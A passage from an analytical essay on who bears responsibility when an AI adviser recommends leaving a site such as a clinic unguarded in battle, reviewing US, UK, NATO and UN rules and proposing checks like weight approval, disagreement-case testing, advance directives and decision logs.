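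Elish's argument can withstand this objection, because Elish claims only that the nearest person's share of the blame can exceed his share of control, not that he is innocent. Devitt adds that decades of research had shown that attention drifts when people monitor a reliable machine, so Uber should have expected it. An army that gives a commander 200 sound recommendations and then two minutes to catch a bad one has also created a predictable failure. The inquiry should therefore ask what an ordinary competent officer would have done with the same screen, time and orders.

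Devitt's military example is the Kunduz attack. She says no one at higher levels took responsibility for the human and technical systems that led to it. The account she quotes lists a general among those punished, so the aircrew and the soldiers on the ground were not the only ones blamed. But according to the same account, Médecins Sans Frontières asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible and never received an answer. The Kunduz and Uber cases show how people close to the harm can end up with the blame, but they can't show how often this happens, and neither involved advice on where to post guards.

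In the clinic case, the person nearest the harm might be a platoon leader who carried out the commander's order to move the guards. The families could be angry at him, although he knew nothing about the adviser. He would deserve blame only if he had seen something the commander had not, such as newly arrived patients, and failed to report it.

Devitt suggests that researchers look for such mismatches before anyone dies by asking each person, after an exercise, at which points he felt responsible for the decision, free to apply his own judgement, and capable of making it. If a commander says he never felt free to reject a plan, his approval may mean little. The answers would be less useful after a real loss, because people then have reasons to describe themselves as powerless. They also show only what people felt. The cadets in the drone study by Salatino and colleagues felt less responsible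 when they worked with AI, but that did not reduce their actual responsibility.

### Each person answers for a part

Bode notes that legal scholars sometimes respond to claims of a responsibility gap by assigning shared responsibility to the people who design and use a system. For the clinic, these people would include those who set the weights, supplied the data, and built, approved, or used the software. Blanchard and Bruun call the difficulty of tracing a result through so many people the "many hands problem".

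Devitt also allows an organisation to bear moral responsibility. She relies on Neta Crawford, who separates genuine accidents from systemic harm, which comes from an organisation's rules, procedures and training. Harm caused by the clinic's default looks systemic, because the same number could leave a clinic exposed in one battle after another. Critics reply that an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame. That matters less if the purpose of holding it responsible is to make it change its procedures or pay compensation.

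The danger, as at Minab, is that when many people share responsibility, it stops mattering to any of them. Holland Michel argues that adding points of human involvement can make it harder to identify who is responsible. He also thinks it is unfair to shift blame back to builders and testers who acted in good faith.

One person's blame does not reduce another's. If two sentries both fall asleep, neither is less to blame because the other slept too. Likewise, the commander's failure to warn the clinic does not lessen the staff officer's blame for failing to replace the default. A court may have to divide compensation into percentages, but an inquiry into fault can examine each person's act separately.

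The developer's responsibility depends on what he told others. If he marked 0.6 as a placeholder and the manual required a staff officer to replace it, he acted reasonably, though a program that would not run without a proper value would have been safer. If he left the default undocumented, the armed force had little chance of correcting it, and he or his employer carries much more of the blame. In either case, the officer who accepted the software should have asked for a list of defaults.

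Sharing responsibility therefore requires assigning tasks to named people before the battle. Holland Michel proposes that armed forces map the ways in which a system and its users might fail, and ask who would be ultimately responsible for each failure. If responsibility were divided only afterwards, everyone would be tempted to describe their own task narrowly. Sharing responsibility works best alongside a limited version of the first position, in which the commander must explain the order and everyone else must explain their own contribution to it.

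Blanchard and Bruun warn that relying on AI early in planning can make it harder to explain how a decision to use force was made. The same problem could arise with a decision to withdraw guards. For each act in the chain, the table uses the clinic case to list people who could have known about a problem. The records would have to show whether they did know.

| Act | Who could have known | Who could have changed it | What record would prove it |
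|---|---|---|---|
| Setting priorities | The superiors who ordered the company to hold four buildings, and the commander once he compared the order with his 12 teams | The superiors, by dropping a task or sending more troops | The order, the reasons for defending each building, and any request for more troops |
| Encoding weights | The developer who entered 0.6, and the staff officer whose job was to replace it | The developer, or the staff officer if the software let him edit the weight | A history of each weight, showing who entered it, when, and whether it was a default |
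| Testing | The test team, if it tried cases with a clinic, and the officer who accepted the software | The test team, by reporting the fault, and the officer, by refusing the software until the developer fixed it | The test cases and results, the list of defaults, and the signed acceptance |
| Supplying data | The data keeper, and any platoon leader who saw patients in the clinic | The data keeper, by updating the entry | Dated entries with their sources, and reports that arrived but did not reach the database |
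| Presenting options | The display's designers, and the operator who chose which plans to show | The designers, by marking unguarded buildings, and the operator, by showing a plan that guarded the clinic | A copy of the screen as the commander saw it, with the plans it left out |
| Approving | The commander, and any staff officer who reviewed the plan with him | The commander, by rejecting the plan or ordering a warning to the clinic | His view before he saw the recommendation, the time he had, his order and his reason for it |
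| Executing | The platoon leader who moved the guards | The platoon leader, by reporting patients and asking for confirmation, and the commander, while the guards could still return | The radio log, and the times and positions of each team |

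## Whether existing rules reach an adviser that allocates forces

Most of the detailed rules on military AI apply to weapons, so they often don't cover software that only recommends where to post guards. Broader policies do cover it, but they mostly set general principles, and several are not binding. So whether anyone had a duty to check the clinic's default weight of 0.6 before the battle would depend largely on which country's army was using the software.

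### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds the military services, the combatant commands and every other part of the department when they develop, test or use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It does not cover the company commander's adviser, because it excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems".

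The directive mainly requires that weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this wording from the 2012 version without clearing up its ambiguities. Even without the exclusion, the phrase would not cover the clinic case, because moving guards away from a building is not a use of force.

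Several of the other requirements would have helped there. The people who work with a weapon must be able to audit its data sources, which might have revealed the 0.6. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The weapon needs new approvals if its intended environment or mission later changes substantially. Under this directive, an army could take an adviser tested in open country into a city without any of these steps.

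Whether the directive applies to the calculation depends on whether it is part of a weapon system. It would be if engineers built it into a Patriot battery to divide interceptors among sites. Even then, the senior review does not apply to defensive weapons that a person supervises and that intercept objects such as missiles during a saturation attack on an occupied installation. A defender is most likely to have to leave something exposed during such an attack, because it sends more weapons than the defence can easily handle.

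On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force. The order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command but does not instruct the department to extend the directive to advisers. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points to the more basic problem that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

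Unmanned vehicles could make the boundary harder to apply. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that US Army guidance of 1 October calls for faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028. If a plan sent armed robots instead of soldiers to three buildings, the directive would cover the robots but might not cover the separate program that left the fourth building without one.

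### US policy on AI that is not a weapon

The Pentagon adopted general principles for AI in February 2020. They apply to all its "AI capabilities", so they cover an AI adviser. Personnel must use appropriate judgement and care and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use. The people involved must also have an appropriate understanding of the system's data sources and design.

In 2021 the Pentagon added a memo with six tenets for putting responsible AI into practice, including real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how well the tenets were working in a report of 14 October 2026. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the memo has limited force because "it's not a department instruction".

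The GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools to improve tactical decisions. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Such monitoring is how an army would find out that one default was leaving clinics exposed in battle after battle. Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department, and some were at an early stage.

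The office in charge of this work had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, 2026). Of 64 planned efforts on responsible AI, 29 were incomplete in April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. At a May 2025 hearing, Representative Don Bacon complained that the department "often struggles with too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

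Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been pushing for faster adoption, and its January 2026 memo called for an "AI-first" fighting force. NSPM-11 followed in June and applies to all AI that the military and intelligence agencies adopt. It requires these systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when necessary.

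NSPM-11 also makes commanders accountable for protecting free speech and privacy and for avoiding ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, but those duties have little to do with which building loses its guards. The memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court, so families from the clinic could not sue under it. But it orders a new policy on governing AI in national security systems and standard methods for testing those systems, and either could affect AI advisers more directly.

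The military's new targeting doctrine, which it approved in April but did not publish, covers what American forces fire at rather than which sites they protect. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but did not define the term. It might include a decision to leave a clinic unguarded.

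Congress has legislated on human control of AI mainly for nuclear weapons. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 states a policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use them. The 2026 act tells the Pentagon to form a team to assess and oversee its AI models, which could include the model behind an adviser. The 2027 bill was not yet final in early October. The Senate committee's version would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, but this alone would not give anyone authority over an adviser's weights.

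### British and NATO policy

The UK's rules apply more clearly to AI advisers. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers AI across defence, whether or not it is part of a weapon. Defence staff must follow this directive, though it is departmental policy and not an act of Parliament. Each main defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams must assess and manage ethical risks.

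JSP 936 puts into practice five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. Under one, "human responsibility for AI-enabled systems must be clearly established". Another requires teams to consider a system's effects on people throughout its life. A British team building the clinic's adviser would therefore have had reason to consider patients who might lose their guards. But the team could have recorded "civilian harm" as a risk, assigned it an owner and still left the default at 0.6, because JSP 936 does not tell teams how to value one site against another.

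NATO's six principles of responsible use, which the allies adopted in October 2021, apply to the AI applications that they and NATO develop or consider for deployment, so they would cover an adviser. The relevant principle is that "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability". The principles are a political commitment, so ignoring them would not by itself break international law. In a multinational force, one ally may supply the software, another the site data and a third the company commander, and all three can support clear human responsibility without agreeing who should have replaced the default.

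### Legal reviews of new weapons

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but its policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

The Protocol does not define "means" or "method", so lawyers can disagree about whether an adviser is either one. There is a good argument that software that picks targets for missiles is a means of warfare, because it helps determine what the missiles hit. Software that advises where to post guards is further from any attack, but a lawyer could still argue that an army that relies on it to decide which streets to hold has adopted a new method of warfare. Another lawyer could reply that military staffs have long used maps,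 tables and planning software, and that states have not usually treated these as weapons.

Even a state that accepted the wider reading might learn little from the review. Reviewers ask whether using the system would be unlawful, and giving a clinic a weight of 0.6 does not break any specific rule. They might object if the software hid medical buildings from the commander, since he could then fail to take feasible precautions. They would find it harder to object to a displayed weight just because they thought it was too low.

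American policy is moving towards lighter review of counter-drone equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September to speed up approval. Lawyers should finish reviewing weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need, and systems that are not weapons, such as the memo's example of a passive sensor, will not face extensive review. Software that recommends which buildings get the few available drone interceptors might also count as a non-weapon system, although it could affect the people inside much more than a passive sensor would.

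### The international texts

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024. The resolution affirms that international law applies to the matters it governs throughout a military AI system's life. This includes AI advisers, but such resolutions are not legally binding. A year later, a second resolution arranged for states to hold informal exchanges on the subject in Geneva in 2026.

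In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). The document that states endorsed at the 2024 summit in Seoul also covers military AI in general, not just weapons, and states that people can never transfer responsibility to machines. Its provisions on human judgement and control, however, focus on the use of force, like those of the American directive. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, supported the final declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

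The process also produced an independent commission, which published its report in September 2025. *Responsible by Design* covers decision support and makes a non-binding recommendation that states build responsibility into a system from the start. For the clinic, that would mean examining the default at the time the developer chose it.

The talks on autonomous weapons could eventually produce binding rules, but probably not for AI advisers. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the talks cover systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. An adviser that proposes moving a platoon does not select or engage targets.

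The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. States gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

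The ICRC regretted the outcome and noted that in October 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and limits on other autonomous weapons. Even if states agreed to all of this, the treaty would not cover the adviser in the clinic case.

### Whether a supplier may set limits

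If governments do not regulate an adviser, its maker could try to limit its use by contract. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tried this with the Pentagon, seeking assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to watch Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. According to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, Hegseth sought to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

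By the start of October, an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline listed beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Such a ruling shows that a supplier who insists on usage limits can lose the customer, though it does not necessarily make those limits unlawful. Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have covered an AI adviser on guard posts.

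NSPM-11 strengthens the government's position. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as requiring agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is narrower, because it covers a company's power to interfere with a system and does not mention companies that ask for limits during negotiations.

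A developer could probably still build a safeguard that leaves control with the army. It could, for example, program the adviser not to rank any plan until an officer had entered a weight for each medical building. The officer could remove this block by entering the weights, so the company could not stop the army from using the software. A remote switch that let the company turn off the adviser whenever its advice left a clinic exposed would give the company that power.

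### Reasons for and against extending the rules

The US government's main reason for light regulation is speed. In NSPM-11, the Trump administration blames its predecessors for "undue bureaucracy" and argues that competitors are adopting military AI with little regard for human oversight. Under the counter-drone memo, commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Delay can lead to deaths. If an adviser would help companies save more buildings, holding it back for a year of reviews leaves people exposed in the meantime.

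Governments can also argue that advisory software needs fewer special rules because a commander, not the software, gives the order. The commander is already subject to the law of armed conflict and to military discipline, whatever advice the software gives. A rule for every program that influences a commander would also be hard to limit, since it might cover weather forecasts and fuel spreadsheets.

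Critics reply that a commander's approval may be a weak safeguard, because poor advice can sway him as it swayed some of the cadets and drone players in the experiments. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, rejects the idea that responsible AI slows a force down. He told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because good testing shows users what a system can and cannot do.

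The critics have the better argument on scope. The main reason to regulate an adviser more lightly than an autonomous weapon is that a commander is present, so an armed force that relies on this reason should make sure he can see what he gives up by following the advice. Whether the software fires anything is a poor guide to how many people its advice can endanger. The government's point about delay still matters in deciding how strict the rules should be. A force could require someone to check the weights the software gives to hospitals and homes without putting every planning tool through the approvals it uses for autonomous weapons.

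### Who may approve the weights

| Rules | Do they cover an adviser on guard posts? | The closest they come to a rule on weights |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Only if it is part of a weapon system | The people involved must be able to audit data sources |
| US principles for AI | Yes | Personnel must understand the data and design |
| NSPM-11 | Yes | Users must be able to monitor and correct the system |
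| JSP 936 | Yes | Teams must assess effects on people and establish who is responsible |
| NATO principles | Yes | Clear human responsibility |
| Article 36 | Disputed | Reviewers must ask whether use would be unlawful |
| UN resolutions and REAIM texts | Yes | International law applies, and people remain responsible |
| Weapons convention talks | No | None |

None of these instruments specifies who may approve the relative weights given to sites. A developer's default, a staff officer's estimate and a general's signed decision could all satisfy a requirement for human responsibility, provided someone recorded who set the weight. The instruments also do not settle whether a company commander may change a weight during a battle, or whether health officials should help set the weight for a hospital.

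Armed forces can assign this kind of authority, as they do in American air defence, where the joint force commander approves the critical asset list. But whoever turns a ranked list into numerical weights still has a choice to make. Suppose a commander ranks a clinic above a radio mast and has four teams left for one of them. The forecast chance of an attack is 50% for the clinic and 80% for the mast, and the guards would improve either building's chance of surviving an attack by the same amount. If the clinic's weight is 1 and the mast's is 0.9, the software multiplies each weight by the chance of an attack, gets 0.5 for the clinic and 0.72 for the mast, and sends the teams to the mast. If the mast's weight is 0.5, its score falls to 0.4 and the clinic gets the teams. Both sets of weights follow the commander's ranking, so an officer or developer with no authority to choose between the two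 buildings could do so by setting the mast's weight.

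## Which checks suit a decision to sacrifice a site

Existing rules leave open who may approve the weights, so an armed force that uses an AI adviser has to design its own checks, which can come before, during or after a battle. Each check takes someone's time, and any of them can become a signature given without thought.

Most proposals start from meaningful human control, a term from debates about autonomous weapons. It means that a person understands a decision, can change it and has to answer for it. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, extend the idea to software that gives advice. They argue that an officer who formally makes the decision may lack the time or information to do more than approve the software's proposal, which they call a "procedural façade of control".

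Their condition is that people can judge whether the software has perceived the situation correctly, form a considered view of its recommendations, foresee the likely effects of acting on them, and filter out bad information and advice. They consider it especially important for advisers that a person acts as a fail-safe, catching errors the software misses. For force allocation, this condition must also require that the commander know which values produced the recommendation. He could verify every fact about the clinic and still not know that a developer had given it a weight of 0.6.

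Amoroso and colleagues also distinguish inherent time pressure, as when a nuclear missile will land within 30 minutes, from induced time pressure, which arises when superiors expect people to keep up with the machine. Attackers six minutes from a building create inherent pressure, but a headquarters that wants an order within a minute of every recommendation induces pressure that it can remove by changing what it expects.

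### Approving the weights and fixed rules

Before a battle, a named officer can approve the weights and any fixed rules. Their approval addresses the failure in the clinic case, where a developer's default decided which building mattered least. American air defence shows that armed forces can assign this authority, but it does not show that assigning it leads to better choices.

An officer who signs a list of 200 weights probably doesn't understand what he is approving, because few people can say what a weight of 0.6 means in practice. Asking him to make concrete choices would be a better check. For example, would he use his last four teams to guard a clinic with a 50% chance of attack or a radio mast with an 80% chance? If he picks the clinic, and guards would help either site equally, the mast's weight must be less than 0.625 times the clinic's. Twenty such questions at five minutes each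 would take 100 minutes, all before the fighting starts. If his answers contradict each other, the staff will know that he hasn't thought through at least one of the choices.

Fixed rules suit protections the officer would not trade for anything. One such rule might forbid withdrawing the last guards from an occupied hospital without warning its staff. However, a fixed rule can delay a move or hold troops where no attack comes. It becomes a formality if commanders waive it in most battles, so each waiver should record who granted it and why.

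### How high the authority should sit

In June 1944 Germany began attacking London with V-1s, pilotless aircraft that carried a bomb. German controllers asked their spies in London to report where the bombs landed, but many of them were by then working for Britain. According to LSE's *London under attack* (2016), the British thought the Germans were aiming at Charing Cross, a railway station in the centre, and noticed that the bombs fell short on average. The double agents could persuade the Germans to shorten the range by reporting that the bombs were landing too far north. More bombs would then fall south of the centre.

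The agents could not lie freely. The blogger telescoper (2014) explains in *Doodlebug Summer* that some V-1s hit well-known places and others carried radio transmitters, so the Germans could check some reports for themselves.

The website Flying Bombs and Rockets reports that the Germans shortened the range and that V-1s fell on suburbs such as Croydon, Bromley and Lewisham. It also says that the Home Secretary, Herbert Morrison, clashed with Winston Churchill, asking "Who are we to play God?", and lost the argument. Forces War Records also reports unease among the few in government who knew of the deception, including Morrison. It says the deception saved many lives in the crowded centre but put other people in danger. It is uncertain how much of this the deception caused, because the bombs were already falling short.

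Morrison's objection is a serious one because the deception pushed danger towards people who would otherwise have faced less of it, which goes beyond withholding protection. But not interfering with the German aim would also have been a choice, and would probably have led to more deaths in the centre. A company commander who strengthens three buildings can similarly shift danger to the fourth if the attackers notice and turn to it.

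Ministers should make the choice between whole districts because they answer to the residents of both, and in 1944 they had time to argue. A company commander has no such mandate and cannot wait for a minister to decide. Political leaders could decide in advance whether a force may shift danger from some civilians to others, and for what purposes. A senior commander, advised by the city's health and emergency officials, would then approve the weights for that city. The company commander would be allowed to change a weight only when the facts changed, for example when a clinic's patients had left, and would report the change.

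Putting the decision at a high level does not open it to scrutiny. Hansard (1944), the record of the British Parliament, reports that on 6 July 1944 Morrison declined to publish more about where the bombs were falling, because the information would help the enemy. He may well have been right, but people in Croydon could not object to a policy they did not know about. Any objection on their behalf came from a minister arguing in private. A meeting to approve weights could likewise assign someone to speak for the people at the lowest-ranked site. That might add an hour, and it would be a formality if the others always outvoted that person without recording why.

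### Tests on cases where people disagree

Approving weights achieves little if the software doesn't follow them, or follows them only in easy cases. Testers can check for this by using cases on which qualified people disagree, such as whether to protect a clinic with 40 patients or a pumping station that supplies a district.

Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, suggest scoring an adviser's recommendations against courses of action that experts have defined. This works when the experts agree. If ten officers split six to four over whether to sacrifice the clinic, scoring the software on whether it matches the six would reward it for presenting a disputed answer as correct. Testers could instead check that the plan follows from the approved weights, that it stays the same when they rename the buildings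 or reorder the database, and that the screen shows the option the other four officers preferred.

The published trials of battlefield advisers did not include this kind of test, so the case for it rests on argument rather than trial results. Wolf gives it some legal support. He notes that discussion of how to verify targets with AI has focused on the human operator's time, knowledge and biases, and argues that precautions outside the operator's control are possible and sometimes necessary.

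If ten officers each spent ten minutes per case on 50 cases, the test would take about 83 hours of their time. The delay in fielding the software would matter more if the software would have saved buildings in the meantime. If developers see the cases in advance and adjust the software to pass them, the test becomes a formality, so testers should withhold some cases.

### Advance control directives

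A commander can also make some decisions before the battle and write them down. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes advance control directives for autonomous weapons that act too fast or too far away for people to intervene. They are modeled on advance care directives, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide.

To prepare a directive, a commander works through scenarios with lawyers, technical experts and experienced officers in a simulation, where they can slow a fast battle down until they understand each step. The directive then sets out the missions it covers, the limits on the system, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and which records the system must keep. The officer who signs it needs to know the system thoroughly, and Devitt suggests that the officer's superiors should also understand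 the system and accept ultimate responsibility for its use. She adds that commanders must answer for inaction too, for example if an autonomous vessel passes a stranded boat that it could have helped.

Devitt wrote about weapons, but the idea suits force allocation because a company can often foresee which shortages it will face. A directive for the four buildings might state that the ministry loses its guards first if the company falls below 12 teams and the ministry's staff have left. It might also require the clinic to keep its guards if nobody can reach the commander. During the battle, the adviser would apply choices that the commander had made before the enemy approached.

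Devitt acknowledges that medical care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but that much research has failed to link them to important outcomes. Conditions near the end of life change quickly, and patients and doctors find it hard to discuss every possibility in enough depth. She replies that an autonomous system, unlike a patient, can have a limited set of functions and will not change its mind. That helps less with the four buildings, where circumstances can change even if the adviser is consistent. For example, families may move into the ministry's basement.

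A directive can save minutes in battle, but following it after the situation has changed could get people killed. It therefore needs conditions under which it lapses, such as new reports of civilians in a building. It can also become a template that commanders sign without reading. Devitt argues that misleading or incomplete information undermines a patient's medical directive, and that a commander who receives only part of the facts cannot take full moral responsibility for a military one.

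### Checks during the battle

#### The commander's own estimate

Before the adviser shows its plan, the commander can name the building he would give up. This addresses anchoring, which Amoroso and colleagues offer as one explanation for why people tend to go along with software. They also cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people treat the information in front of them as all there is. A commander who has already thought about a clinic is less likely to overlook it when it is missing from the screen.

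The evidence for making an estimate before seeing the AI's advice is mixed. In the deference experiments, many people gave up an answer they had already committed to, so an earlier estimate does not prevent deference, though it makes deference visible afterwards. Committing to an estimate first could also make a commander stubborn. Amoroso and colleagues warn of "selective adherence", in which people accept advice only when it matches what they already believed.

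It may help to ask him where he expects the attack and which building he would save if all four were equally likely to be attacked. He has good reason to defer to accurate software about where the attack will come, but not about how much each building matters. Answering might take 15 to 30 seconds. If he gives the same answers every time, or looks at the plan before answering, the check has become a formality.

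#### The site given up and the next-best plan

The screen can show which building would lose its guards, along with the best plan that keeps them there. This addresses omissions and what a commentary in War on the Rocks calls the "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. In the twelve-team example, the display might read: "Clinic unguarded, 40 people inside, record six hours old. Best plan that guards every building saves 2.0 instead of 2.4."

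No experiment has tested such a display with commanders, but reading it takes perhaps ten seconds and does not delay troops who are already moving. The record's age gives the commander a reason to call the platoon leader who can see the clinic. The display would lose its effect if every plan came with a page of warnings, and Amoroso and colleagues advise designers not to overload users with irrelevant information.

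#### A warning when the choice is close

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from a defence company and a research institute, includes a mock-up of a submarine's surveillance screen. When the software cannot classify a vessel as military or civilian, a warning with a request for the user's help covers the main view. In one example, the software cannot classify a fishing boat with confidence because it has misidentified the boat's harpoon as a sign of a warship. A coloured overlay shows the user which part of the image caused the mistake.

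An adviser could give a similar warning when a small change in a weight would reverse its plan. Suppose the clinic's weight is 0.95 and each of the other three buildings has a weight of 1. Leaving the clinic unguarded saves 2.4 on the weighted scale, and leaving another building unguarded saves 2.36. The commander would learn that guarding the clinic lowers the weighted total by only 0.04. He could then choose on other grounds, such as which building's occupants can leave most easily.

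The warning takes a few seconds to read, but in a city where many buildings have similar weights, it could appear so often that people would stop reading it. Developers could limit it to cases where the two plans expose different numbers of people or where one exposes a legally protected object. They should also apply it to forecasts, since a change of a few percentage points can also reverse a plan.

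#### Referral to a superior

If a plan exposes a hospital or school, the software can refer it to a higher headquarters. Braga and colleagues propose a similar check, in which a person must approve any recommendation that would affect operations or weapons, and each level of command has different permissions. Their proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested it.

Referral takes longer than the other checks, and its value depends on what the superior can offer. In the twelve-team example, suppose that asking a superior makes the move too late half the time, leaving the company with three teams at each building. The average then falls from 2.4 buildings to 2.2. If the superior can send four more teams in time, every building gets four and the average rises to 3.2. Referral therefore raises the overall average above 2.4 only if he can send those teams in more than one case in five. If he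 can only approve or reject the move, referral delays it without improving protection, unless he spots a mistake.

The company also needs to know what happens if nobody answers. A default that keeps the clinic's guards in place after 60 seconds without an answer would favour the clinic over the other buildings. The officer who approves the weights should also choose the default.

Braga and colleagues would measure the cost of human oversight by how often people override the software and how long they take to approve its recommendations. Both numbers are useful, but it is risky to assume that lower is better. A superior who approves everything in five seconds would score well whether the advice was excellent or he had stopped reading it. Trainers could distinguish the two cases by putting plans they know are bad into exercises and counting how many he catches.

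#### Delegation that shrinks with uncertainty

The software's authority can also depend on how certain the situation is. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulate this for a planned cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city, which might cut hospital data links. In their model, the software's authority changes at the rate

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

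where shared awareness means how far the person and the software agree about the situation. Their score for proportionality was positive for only 44% of the planning period. By their criterion, the planners would have to delay the attack, abandon it or plan again.

Uncertainty is a weak check on the software's authority in this formula. Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so authority rises at a rate of 0.18. Even if uncertainty rose to 1, the rate would still be slightly above zero, and the software would keep gaining authority until trust or shared awareness fell. Maathuis and Cools chose these numbers for a simulation without human participants, so the 44% illustrates the method and is not evidence about real staffs.

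A simpler rule might work for the four buildings. In the earlier example, giving up a building was the better plan only if the chance of an attack on all four exceeded 56%. When the forecast was between 45% and 65%, the software could show both plans and recommend neither. But uncertainty is often greatest when the commander is busiest, so he would have to choose between the plans himself when he had the least attention to spare. Maathuis and Cools's equation for mental load does not capture this problem, because in it the load falls as the person does more of the work himself. The rule would also rarely apply if the software reported more confidence than its record justified, because few forecasts would fall between 45% and 65%.

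### Records and inquiries

An inquiry can learn most if the system stores four things separately: the commander's own estimate, the software's proposal, the order, and the commander's reason for it. Comparing the order with his estimate shows whether he changed his mind, and comparing it with the proposal shows whether he followed the advice. His reason matters because it may differ from the basis for the software's proposal. For example, the software may have ranked a clinic last because of its low weight, while he gave it up because he believed it was empty.

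The system can store most of this automatically, and he can give his reason in a ten-second voice message. If he chose from a menu with "military necessity" at the top instead, the reason would soon become meaningless. Amoroso and colleagues note that an officer who overrides software may take the blame if he is wrong, whereas one who follows bad advice can blame the machine. A log that marks only overrides as exceptions would strengthen the incentive to follow the advice, so the log should require a reason for accepting a sacrifice as well as for rejecting one.

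For the inquiry itself, War on the Rocks points to the American review of the mistaken 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which reconstructed what the analysts saw and assumed. It argues that armed forces could not learn in this way if nobody could follow the software's reasoning. Investigators should not report to the command they are investigating, but the general who examined the Minab strike did.

Inquiries should also cover sites that survived. An army that investigates only losses will miss every bad decision that the enemy did not exploit. Reviewing a random sample of 20 exposed sites a month, at a day each, would occupy roughly one full-time investigator. Secrecy may delay publication, as it did in 1944, but setting a date in advance would make it harder for officials to delay indefinitely.

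### Human command and the cost of delay

Amoroso and colleagues want designers to slow down high-stakes decisions, commanders to divide responsibilities clearly, and trainers to teach "reflective skepticism" about software. They would write these measures into a treaty or, failing that, into national military manuals. The main objection is that a slower decision can also lead to deaths, since guards who leave two minutes late may reach a building after the attackers.

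In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) make a version of this objection, arguing that direct human control gives up the speed that makes autonomous systems useful and may require a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam. They instead propose meaningful human command, which is based on mission command. In mission command, a commander sets the purpose and limits of a task and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. Devitt had earlier used the term "meaningful human command" for her written directives, while Hepworth and colleagues treat the machine more like a subordinate working within its commander's intent.

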